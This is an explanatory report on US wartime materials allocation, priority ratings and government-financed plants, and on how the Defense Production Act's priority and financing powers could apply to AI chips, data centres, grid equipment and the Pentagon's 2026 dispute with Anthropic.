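Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the Munitions Board, joined the War Production Board in September 1942 and designed the replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced on 2 November. The plan allocated materials by product instead of by plant. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, because almost every weapon contained at least one of them and a factory that could not get metal had little use for extra rubber or machine time. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

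1. Each *claimant agency* worked out what it needed. There were seven at first, among them the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the Lend-Lease administration, which supplied the Allies, and an office that claimed on behalf of civilians. A claim was a production schedule multiplied by a bill of materials, such as the number of tanks per month times the tons of plate per tank.
2. The board's metal divisions estimated what the mills would produce in the coming quarter.
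3. A Requirements Committee compared the claims with the supply and allotted each agency a tonnage for the quarter. An agency that got less than it had claimed had to cut its schedule, and it chose what to cut.
4. The agency divided its tonnage among its prime contractors. Each received an allotment with an identifying number and an authorized production schedule.
5. The prime contractor kept what its own plant needed and passed the rest on to its subcontractors, who did the same with theirs. Nobody could hand out more than they had received.
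6. Whoever needed the metal ordered it from a mill and quoted the allotment number, and the mill filled the order.

This chain suited goods made to order for one customer. It would not have worked for ball bearings or small motors, whose makers sold to many customers and could hardly collect a share of metal from each. The board gave those makers their metal directly, much as it had under the earlier plan. Ratings also remained in use for materials and parts outside the three metals. In early 1943 the board began scheduling valves, heat exchangers and similar components factory by factory, because escort ships, synthetic rubber plants and aviation fuel refineries all needed the same ones.

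The plan depended on honest claims. If two agencies each claim the 65 tons they need from a supply of 100, and the committee cuts everyone in proportion, each gets 50. If one of them claims 85 instead, it gets 57 and the other gets 43. The committee guarded against inflated claims with bills of materials, which an engineer could check against an actual tank. Small firms complained that allotments reached them late or not at all. Most of the rise in munitions output came before the plan was fully in force, so the plan cannot account for it.

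### 130 orders for 100 units

Suppose the mills can supply 100 units of steel in a quarter but receive top-rated orders for 130: 50 for bombers, 50 for ships and 30 for tanks. If the mills fill equally rated orders by delivery date and the tanks are due last, the tanks get no steel that quarter.

| Programme | Wanted | All hold the top rating | Bombers and tanks get a higher one | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
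| Bombers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Ships | 50 | 50 | 20 | 36 |
| Tanks | 30 | 0 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With equal ratings, the tank programme gets no steel, although nobody decided that tanks mattered least. Officials can give it a higher rating, but then the shipyards lose 30 units and the Navy has good reason to demand the same rating. Once the Navy gets it, 130 units of orders again share the top rating. The quotas in the last column are a guess at what a committee might choose. They don't increase the supply of steel, but every programme knows its share before the quarter starts and can plan accordingly.

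The difference grows when a product needs several scarce parts at once. Suppose the government has ordered 130 aircraft, each needing an engine, a propeller and a set of landing gear, and each part comes from a different supplier that can make only 100. If each supplier works through its top-rated orders in its own sequence, an aircraft has a 77 percent chance (100/130) of getting any one part and a 46 percent chance (0.77 cubed) of getting all three. On average, only 59 aircraft are completed.

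| Scarce parts per aircraft | Complete aircraft, unluckiest sequences | Complete aircraft, random sequences (average) | Complete aircraft, quotas for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 77 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 59 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 100 |

Ratings would also yield 100 aircraft if all the suppliers happened to use the same sequence, but real suppliers don't know each other's sequences. The unused parts aren't wasted, since an aircraft that lacks a propeller this quarter may get one in the next. But if orders keep arriving at 130 a quarter, there are always unfinished airframes, and their owners keep the engines.

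Quotas produce the same result as a shared queue because officials first cut the schedule to 100 aircraft, then allot matching sets of materials. This works only if the bill of materials is right. If the committee overestimates the aluminium an aircraft needs by 10 percent, the surplus sits unused in a warehouse because it has already been allotted.

### Orders that stopped civilian production

The board could also reduce the number of claimants by banning entire products. It ordered carmakers to stop building passenger cars, and the last ones left the factories on 10 February 1942. Officials rationed the roughly half a million cars already in stock to doctors, police and other essential users. Similar orders that year ended production of refrigerators, radios and most other metal household goods.

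These bans freed factories as well as metal, which neither a rating nor a quota does by itself. They worked best when the idle factory could make something the war needed. In October 1942 the board closed the gold mines, expecting the miners to move to copper, but few did. The mine owners sued for compensation, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed them nothing.

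### What Title I of the Defense Production Act allows now

The Defense Production Act of 1950 included powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, but Congress let those lapse at the first renewal in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Title I, which survived, covers priorities and allocations. Under section 101, the president can require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The section excludes employment contracts.

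The Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System uses only two ratings, DX and DO. DX orders go before DO orders, which go before unrated ones. Between orders with the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The rating passes down the supply chain as it did in 1940. The Pentagon rates nearly everything it buys, about 300,000 orders a year, and keeps DX for a short list of programmes such as nuclear missiles. The DO rating hasn't lost much force through overuse, mainly because military orders are a small share of most industries' sales.

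The U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order that took effect on 5 August, shows how one agency applies the rules. A supplier with a rated contract must meet its terms even at the expense of earlier, unrated customers. Energy's definition of national defence includes energy production, critical infrastructure and space as well as the armed forces. Under the order, any request for allocation is "extraordinary" and goes to the department's senior leadership. A minor rule can also raise ratings. When several programmes pay for one indivisible component, it takes the highest rating any of them holds. That makes sense for a single component, but if many programmes shared parts with a DX project, much of their buying would become DX too.

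More officials can now issue these orders. *Fingerlakes1.com*'s *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that in September President Trump let the two departments use the energy powers independently. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that in December the Interior Department issued its own rule on rated and allocation orders, largely copied from Energy's. Priority ratings lost their value in the early 1940s partly because so many offices could grant them.

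The president must judge an order under these powers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these additional findings as a condition on all of Title I, although the statute requires them only for that use. A Controlled Materials Plan for chips would need them, but an ordinary rated order for a few thousand chips would not.

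In return, Section 707 protects suppliers from damages when they break other contracts to obey a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered about a hundred airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976, partly on the grounds that the protection also covered informal government requests for priority. The loss falls on the displaced customer. In late 2020, for example, Horizon Therapeutics ran short of its drug for thyroid eye disease because rated orders for covid vaccines had taken its production slots at a contract manufacturer.

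### The limits in H.R. 7688 and the December deadline

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688, a rewrite of the DPA, by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would make three changes that matter for ratings:

- An order would have to be necessary for national defence. "Necessary or appropriate" would no longer do.
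- Control of a material's civilian distribution could last only one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress that the extension was essential.
- The powers could be used only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as a limit on Title I generally. But the requirement appears in the sentence about civilian distribution, so on a literal reading the Pentagon could keep rating its purchases in peacetime. Even the broader reading is a fairly loose limit, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time, and Trump declared one on energy in January 2025. The time limit is stricter. The Controlled Materials Plan ran for more than two years, and a copy of it under this bill would have to end after about 18 months.

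The bill would also raise the maximum fine for wilful violations from $10,000 to $100,000. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 set the same $10,000 maximum, worth roughly $200,000 today. A possible year in prison is a more serious threat to an executive than the fine.

Congress renews Title I for short periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals and two lapses in the past 40 years, including a lapse in October and November 2025. The law then ran to 30 January 2026, and the defence act of December 2025 extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of the stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into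 Law* (2026).

Congress does not appear to have extended the law again by 5 December, six days before it expires. The most likely vehicle is the annual defence bill. The House passed its version, which would renew the law through 2031, by 216 votes to 212 in July (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The bill was stalled in the Senate, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), and in early October the two chambers were still reconciling their texts, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). House members had offered rival DPA amendments in June, and the choice between them matters more for AI than the renewal date. One, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), carried the Title I limits from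 H.R. 7688. The other, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), changed only the date.

The armed forces would keep some priority powers if the DPA lapsed. During the lapse of 1990–91, which covered the Gulf War, the government fell back on older laws, including a section of the Selective Service Act that allows it to take over the plant of a firm that refuses a military order. Those laws are narrower than the DPA because they serve the armed forces and not, for example, a power company. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that some DPA provisions never expire. These include the liability shield and a ban on using the act to control wages or prices without a vote of Congress.

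### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its two exceptions. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the evening of 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would push military contractors to stop using its models, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate.

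Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label instead of invoking the DPA, so no court had to decide what the DPA allowed. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation during its review.

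The legal answer depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered, which might have been the same model without the contractual restrictions. Section 101 covers services as well as goods, and the president can impose an order on anyone he finds "capable" of performing it. Anthropic was capable, because it was already running Claude on classified networks. The government could argue that a supplier's opinion about how a customer uses a product does not affect its ability to supply it. A steel company could not have refused plate for a battleship because it objected to the ship's mission.

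Anthropic's best reply is that a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Section 707 forbids suppliers to impose different terms on rated orders than on other comparable orders, which implies that they may keep the terms they impose on everybody. Anthropic restricts surveillance and weapons uses for all its customers. But it had negotiated special terms for government work, so the Pentagon could argue that its terms were never uniform. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a limit on use is a term of sale in the way that a price or a payment date is.

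Alternatively, the Pentagon might have demanded a model retrained to carry out tasks that Claude declines. This would have been much harder to defend, because a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, and no such model was on sale. The nearest precedent is from March 2020, when Trump ordered General Motors to accept a contract for ventilators, which it had never sold. But GM was already preparing to make them with a ventilator company and did not fight the order, so the case didn't test the limits of the power.

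Retraining would also depend on particular researchers being willing to do it. Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, so the government could order the company to do the work but could not order its staff to stay. A court might also see a free-speech problem, since deciding what a model will and won't write resembles an editorial choice, but this argument is largely untested for AI models.

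Both versions concern the content of a contract, whereas a priority rating determines only which orders are filled first, and the Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers for Claude. The wartime rating system offers little help when a supplier is ready to deliver, but on terms the buyer dislikes. In the 1940s, officials dealt with that problem mostly through purchasing contracts and, in rare cases, seizure.

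### Chips, memory, transformers and turbines

Shortages in the AI supply chain look more like the wartime problem. A rated order moves the government's order to the front of the queue but does not increase output. Suppose a turbine maker builds 50 large gas turbines a year and has a four-year backlog. If it receives a rated order for 20, filling that order takes about five months, and the 200 turbines in the backlog arrive about five months late. Some of those turbines are for power companies' new plants that grid operators were counting on.

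| Item | Who a rated order could bind | Where the limit lies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, and TSMC's plants in Arizona | TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Government moves ahead of other Nvidia customers |
| Advanced memory | Micron | Korean plants, and Micron's own in Taiwan and Japan | Little change |
| Large transformers | American plants | Imports supply roughly four-fifths | Government moves ahead of American utilities |
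| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, and the American plants of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi | Cast blades and skilled labour | Government moves ahead of power companies |

Allies can help a little through agreements with the Pentagon. More than a dozen countries, including South Korea, have agreed to ask their own firms to honour American priority requests. These agreements are voluntary, and Taiwan does not have one.

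A priority rating increases supply only if it goes to whatever limits a factory's output. If the turbine maker could build 60 a year with more cast blades, a rated order for casting furnaces would shorten the wait for everyone. Wartime officials gave machine tools high ratings for this reason. For transformers, the equivalent might be the special steel in their cores, which only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes in the United States. It would need money for a new production line more than priority for its orders, and Title III of the Defense Production Act covers such funding through loans and purchase commitments.

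One government project would displace few other orders. The $2.8 billion that Nvidia might receive from a 200-megawatt campus is 2.4 percent of its revenue for the October 2026 quarter, or about two days of sales. At that scale a DX rating would work as intended. Ten campuses in one quarter would take about 24 percent of Nvidia's sales. If Washington decided that every leading American lab was doing defence work, most of the order book would carry the same rating, as happened under the Munitions Board in 1941.

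AI campuses, like aircraft builders, also need all their parts at once. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company could end up with chips in inventory because it lacked powered buildings to plug them into. A rated order for chips would make that worse if the transformers were late. Nvidia already does some allocation of its own to avoid this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried not to assign chips to data centres that weren't ready for them.

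A Controlled Materials Plan for AI would probably need to control only chips and grid connections, because AI chips are packaged with their memory. Claimants might be the Pentagon, the national laboratories, the cloud companies and an office for universities and small firms. Officials could easily calculate what a building needs. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts, so a 200-megawatt campus that gets 80 percent of its power to the racks needs roughly 90,000 chips and 17 million gigabytes of fast memory. The same calculation would reveal an allotment of chips without enough power, or of power without enough chips.

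Demand is harder to assess. An Army engineer could check how much armour plate went into a tank, but no one can check whether a lab needs 90,000 chips or 60,000 for its next model, since more computing nearly always helps. Every lab would have reason to claim as much as it could use, and cutting all claims in proportion would favour the lab that exaggerated most. The committee would end up deciding which lab got to build the best model. The wartime Requirements Committee never faced that choice in that form, because it worked from the military's schedules.

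Washington could also ban less essential uses of scarce materials, as it did with cars in the Second World War. The same companies make ordinary memory and the high-bandwidth memory used for AI, which takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte. A ban on using memory in games consoles and cheap laptops would therefore free some capacity for AI. But the Korean firms could sell the same chips to laptop makers elsewhere, as they could under a price ceiling.

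### First call for American buyers

Some proposals would give priority to domestic buyers instead of to government orders. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required companies seeking to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first and that those customers were not waiting behind foreign buyers. Nvidia opposed the measure and denied undersupplying American customers. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, supported it. Congress left it out of the final law that December.

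A narrower version took effect in January 2026, when the Commerce Department allowed case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an earlier-generation chip. Exporters had to certify that American supply was sufficient, and they could ship China no more than half as much computing power as they had sold to American customers in the same chip.

The effect of giving American buyers first call depends on the size of the shortage. If Nvidia has 100 chips and American buyers want 80, the other 20 go abroad and the rule changes nothing. If American buyers want 130, the rule acts as an export ban, and American orders for 30 chips still go unfilled. Nvidia would still choose between Microsoft and a university laboratory, because both have the same priority under the rule.

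In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) to hold back exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves while it decided whether American hospitals needed them. The White House had also pressed 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that other countries would retaliate by blocking their own exports, which could leave the United States with fewer respirators. The dispute ended when 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plants in China.

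That warning applies more strongly to chips, since Taiwan or South Korea could claim first call on the chips made there. A rule aimed only at China carries less of this risk, although China could respond by restricting the rare earths and other materials that chip factories and turbine makers use.

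## Government financing and ownership of plants

Priority ratings and quotas divide up what existing factories can make. In 1940 the United States also needed new factories, and the companies that knew how to run them did not want to pay for them.

### Why companies would not build

Hog Island, near Philadelphia, was the largest shipyard in the world during the First World War and employed 34,000 people, but by 1923 it was useless. Manufacturers remembered what had happened to it. In 1940 Time magazine asked why the stockholders of the car maker Packard should risk $30 million on machinery for aircraft engines when peace might destroy the market. Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel accepted that the country needed new mills, but he expected them to have no commercial value and would not spend his stockholders' money on them. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen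 1944) recounts that Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft in June 1940, and that seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them.

In the First World War, the War Department let contractors add the cost of a new plant to the price of the goods, so the government paid for factories that the contractors kept. According to *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White 1949), the government directly financed only about a tenth of the $6 billion of new plant in 1917–19, but that figure leaves out what it paid through prices. In 1940 officials decided to keep the cost of plants out of supply contracts.

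Their first big offer failed anyway. In June the Reconstruction Finance Corporation agreed to lend the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati at 3 percent interest. The company would repay the loan only from $800 added to the price of each engine, and would then own the plant. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* gives two reasons why Curtiss-Wright refused: orders might stop before the engines had paid for the plant, and the $800 would count towards its profit, which the law capped at 8 percent. The cap probably mattered more, because the company would have owed nothing further if orders had stopped.

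### The five-year tax write-off

Tax rules normally let a company deduct about 5 percent of a building's cost each year and 10 percent of a machine's. A company could deduct the remaining cost of a plant it abandoned, but only in the year it gave the plant up, when it would probably have little profit to offset. The Treasury tried agreeing in advance how much of a plant would be worthless after a contract. This required the secretaries of war and the navy to certify an amount nobody could know, and they refused.

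Government lawyers therefore proposed one fixed period for everyone. Their first draft used four years, their best guess at the length of the emergency. The law of October 1940 set the period at five years, or less if the emergency ended sooner. To qualify, a company needed a *certificate of necessity*, an official finding that the plant was necessary to national defence.

Suppose a company installed $1 million of machinery at the start of 1942. If it had a certificate, it could deduct the whole cost over four years, because the emergency period ended in 1945. The excess profits tax took 81 cents of each extra dollar of profit, after the postwar credit, and the corporate tax rate fell to 38 percent in 1946.

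| | With a certificate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deducted in 1942–45 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax saved in those years, at 81 percent | $810,000 | $324,000 |
| Tax saved after the war, at 38 percent | $0 | $228,000 |
| Cost left to the company | $190,000 | $448,000 |

The certificate was worth $258,000 to this company, and somewhat more because the savings came earlier. The company had bought the machinery for 19 cents on the dollar if it was useful in peacetime, but still lost $190,000 if it was useless. The benefit went mostly to firms that were already earning a lot. A company that owed only the ordinary wartime tax of 40 percent saved $400,000 with a certificate and $388,000 without one.

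Companies used certificates for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of manufacturing investment in the period. War Department certificates covered less than $300,000 each on average, which suggests that most were for additions to existing plants. From 1943, the War Production Board certified only the part of a plant's cost that came from wartime price increases if the plant was likely to be useful in peacetime. Allen-Bradley, a maker of radio parts, sued for the full deduction, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in 1957.

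### The Defense Plant Corporation

Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, thought the government should own the plants it paid for. In a June 1940 memo, summarized in *Public Factories* (Dodge and Sitaraman 2026), he argued that ownership would return to the public what it had paid for, limit war profits, let officials choose the locations, and let the government keep the plants after the war. Senator Robert Taft objected that a corporation with such powers could go into any business it liked. Congress passed the law in June, and the Defense Plant Corporation opened in August.

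The Defense Plant Corporation paid for plants and leased them to private firms. This is the best-known form of the *government-owned, contractor-operated plant*. By the end of the war the corporation had financed about 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion. Henderson (1946), the chairman of its parent agency, gives slightly different figures in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*, which itemizes $9.0 billion of authorizations.

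| Industry | Authorized, 1940–45 |
|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and parts | $3.2 billion |
| Aluminium and magnesium | $1.3 billion |
| Steel and pig iron | $1.1 billion |
| Synthetic rubber | $1.1 billion |
| Guns, shells and other ordnance | $0.5 billion |
| Aviation fuel | $0.3 billion |
| Everything else, including flying schools and housing | $1.5 billion |

These plants accounted for 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber, 90 percent of its magnesium, 71 percent of its aircraft and engines and 58 percent of its aluminium. American Affairs also credits the corporation with about two-thirds of all new industrial capacity, but that was the whole federal government's share. Henderson says his agency and its subsidiaries authorized about half of the federal money, so the corporation's own share was probably closer to a third.

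The armed services paid for most of the rest. The Navy alone signed about 1,000 contracts for almost $2 billion of plant, according to the Navy Department Library. Firms that ran service-owned plants usually received a management fee, while companies that leased plants from the Defense Plant Corporation sold what they made and had more freedom in how they ran them.

### What a lease said

The Defense Plant Corporation's first lease, in September 1940, equipped Packard to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. The corporation bought $8 million of machinery and kept title to it. Britain, which was to receive two of every three engines, put in $16 million. Packard paid the corporation $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the United States government. At the planned 800 engines a month, a third of them for the United States, the rent would have covered the $8 million in 20 months.

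Packard could add this rent, but no other charge for the machinery, to the price of its engines. The Army therefore paid the rent to another part of the government through the price of the engines. This arrangement kept the cost of the machinery separate from the cost of the engines and prevented Packard from ending up with machinery that the Army had paid for.

Packard had an option to buy the machinery, but only as a whole. The price was the original cost plus 4 percent interest a year, minus the smaller of 10 percent depreciation a year or the rent already paid. After three years that came to $6.56 million, and after five years to $5.6 million.

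In many later leases, the corporation charged only a nominal rent, which lowered the price the services paid for the goods. It charged enough to cover wear when a leased plant competed with plants that firms had built with their own money. A few of the largest projects, including the $200 million Geneva steelworks in Utah and the synthetic rubber plants, had no ordinary lease. Private firms ran them for the government's account.

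The War Department or another agency usually requested the plants, and the corporation aimed to act on each request within 24 hours. In about 70 percent of cases, the sponsoring agency paid a fixed share of the cost at once and promised to pay the rest if Congress appropriated the money. According to American Affairs, this made a sponsor's money go up to two and a half times as far, which implies a first payment of about 40 percent. At the end of 1945, the sponsors still owed about $2 billion.

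### Where the risk went

According to Gerald White, leasing appealed to manufacturers because they could not come out of the war in debt for plants they no longer needed. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in FEE's *When the Government Took Over U.S. Investment* (2006) that wartime tax concessions and contract terms moved risk from suppliers to taxpayers, and that direct financing moved the rest.

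He is right about the transfer, but the lease was better for the public than the tax write-off. When a highly taxed company used a write-off certificate, the Treasury bore 81 percent of the plant's cost and the company kept the plant. Under a lease, the public bore the full cost but owned what was left of the plant.

Higgs also argues that most of the government's investment had little value beyond winning the war. He cites $99.4 billion of net government investment in 1942–45, most of it in weapons and bases. Only about $17 billion of the wartime total went to industry. The factories had more postwar value than the weapons, but the government recovered only 35 percent of what the Defense Plant Corporation's plants had cost.

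Some of the terms were poor. In 1941 Jesse Jones, who controlled the parent agency, took over the aluminium negotiations from his staff and bargained in person with the chairman of Alcoa, then the country's only producer of raw aluminium. Under his deal, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of new annual capacity, run most of it and keep 15 percent of the profits, while the government would cover any losses. If demand fell, the government's plants would have to cut output twice as much as Alcoa's own. Durr objected, and resigned that October after Jones also gave Bethlehem Steel better terms than its competitors got. Less than 10 percent of the planned aluminium capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

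Standard terms were faster to agree on and harder for a strong company to change, but the corporation's speed also caused problems. Auditors found after the war that it had not supervised its lessees and could not say exactly how much it had invested in each plant.

The corporation's cheapest programme supported the production of machine tools rather than paying for plants. Toolmakers feared that their orders would disappear, as they had in 1918, so the corporation ordered tools in advance and cancelled each order when a manufacturer bought the tool. It committed about $1.9 billion this way but spent less than $3 million on unsold tools, because manufacturers bought nearly all the tools it had ordered.

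### What Washington offers AI builders

Several current federal offers resemble the wartime ones.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force later offered land at five bases. The developers pay for the buildings and equipment.

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced partnerships with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, and with Nvidia and Oracle for a 100,000-chip supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. In at least some of these partnerships, the companies supply the machines, the laboratory supplies the site and power, and both use the computing. In the 1940s, by contrast, the government supplied the machines and the company ran them.

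In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft will buy the reactor's power.

In August 2025 the government put $8.9 billion into Intel for about 10 percent of the company, using chip subsidies already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in their proceeds. In May 1940 Jerome Frank, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had suggested that the government buy non-voting stock in companies that expanded for defence, but officials chose to own factories instead. The Intel deal was paying off financially by January 2026, when the shares had about doubled in price. But a shareholder without a vote cannot decide which factory Intel builds, as the owner of a plant can.

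**Tax write-offs.** Since 2025 a company can deduct the whole cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the first year. For a campus with $5.6 billion of computing equipment, that saves $1.18 billion of tax that year at the 21 percent rate. The company would otherwise have received the same deductions within six years. At an 8 percent discount rate, getting them earlier is worth about $150 million, or less than 3 percent of the equipment's cost, compared with 26 percent for the wartime certificate. The gap is partly because the tax rate is now much lower and companies don't expect it to fall when an emergency ends. No official has to certify the investment, so the deduction gives the government no say in what companies build. Chip factories get a larger benefit, a tax credit of 35 percent of the investment if construction begins by the end of 2026.

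### Title III and the energy awards

Title III of the Defense Production Act is the closest modern equivalent of the wartime financing powers. It lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production for national defence. To use its main section, the president must find that an item is essential to defence and that industry will not supply it in time without help. On 20 April 2026 President Trump issued five such findings, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, cover grid equipment, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas.

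The Energy Department has drawn on a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports these awards:

| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
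| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Expansion of an oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | Not announced |

The power lines should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, more than enough for one large AI campus. None of the money funds transformer or turbine factories.

Officials announced the last three projects in the three weeks before the November midterm elections. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close race, attended the pipeline announcement, and Representative John McGuire, another Republican with a serious challenger, attended the one for the power lines. Vice President JD Vance announced the refinery expansion on a trip to Texas to campaign for the Republican Senate candidate. The administration says the projects will lower energy costs and strengthen national security, and the political timing does not make a power line less useful.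 But the law that created the fund gave no instructions about which projects to choose, so there is little basis for judging the choices.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favoured industries under a widening definition of national defence. The Biden administration used Title III for clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. Keeping to standard terms may be a partial remedy, since the Defense Plant Corporation's worst deals came when a senior official dropped them. H.R. 7688, the House bill to rewrite the act, would set conditions on buying shares and move the required findings from the president to other officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also raise the limit on unspent money in the act's fund from $750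 million to $2 billion. For 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $30.4 billion under the act, mostly for other purposes such as munitions and minerals.

A purchase commitment for transformers or turbines, modelled on the machine tool orders, would address the current shortage more directly, as well as the old fear of idle capacity, which now concerns the electricity system. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, points out that developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres in the PJM region, about 30 percent of its 2025 summer peak. Some of them ask several utilities to serve the same project, so part of that demand may never exist. In March 2026 the large technology companies pledged to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need. But federal regulators oversee wholesale power while states set most retail rates, and neither can enforce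 the whole promise. New York responded with a one-year halt on very large new data centres, partly to keep residents from paying for unused power lines.

### How China pays for chips and computing

China relies more on state investment funds. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for a third round in May 2024 from the finance ministry, the large state banks and other state investors. The fund buys shares in companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Unlike the US government when it bought into Intel, the Chinese government intended from the start to use share purchases to build up a whole industry.

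China's central government chooses locations for computing centres, and local governments compete to fill them. A 2022 national plan directs data centres to eight regional hubs, several in the west, where power is cheap. Cities also subsidize users. In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers that covered up to 80 percent of a company's bill for rented computing. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

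This has produced the idle capacity that American manufacturers feared in 1940. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure is rough, and demand has grown since. But many local governments had built centres before they had customers, sometimes in places too remote for services that need quick responses. China's state funding is also small beside American private spending. The third round of the Big Fund is less than 25 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

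### What would be left after five years

The government built a bomber plant in Fort Worth, Texas, that opened in 1942. The Air Force still owns it, and Lockheed Martin makes F-35 fighters there. AI chips will not stay useful for that long, because a new generation comes out each year and an old chip soon uses more electricity than a current one for the same work.

Companies and investors disagree about how fast AI chips lose value. Microsoft and Google spread the cost of their servers over six years, while the investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that two or three would be more realistic. Scarcity helps older chips hold their value, and in 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said that its 2020-model Nvidia chips were still fully booked.

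Suppose a government pays for a 200-megawatt campus at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Suppose the chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, while the building and its systems lose their value evenly over 20 years and the power equipment over 30. The last column applies the price formula from Packard's purchase option.

| What the government pays for | Cost | Worth after five years | Left from each $1 billion | Packard option price |
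|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $0.94 billion | $168 million | $3.92 billion |
| Building and its systems | $2.2 billion | $1.65 billion | $750 million | $1.54 billion |
| Power supply | $0.4 billion | $0.33 billion | $833 million | $0.28 billion |
| Whole campus | $8.2 billion | $2.92 billion | $357 million | $5.74 billion |

If the chips lost only 20 percent of their value a year, they would be worth $1.84 billion after five years, and at 40 percent, $0.44 billion. Either way, the government would have to buy a new set every five years to keep the campus competitive. Over 20 years it would buy four sets for about $22 billion at today's price, to go in a building that costs $2.2 billion.

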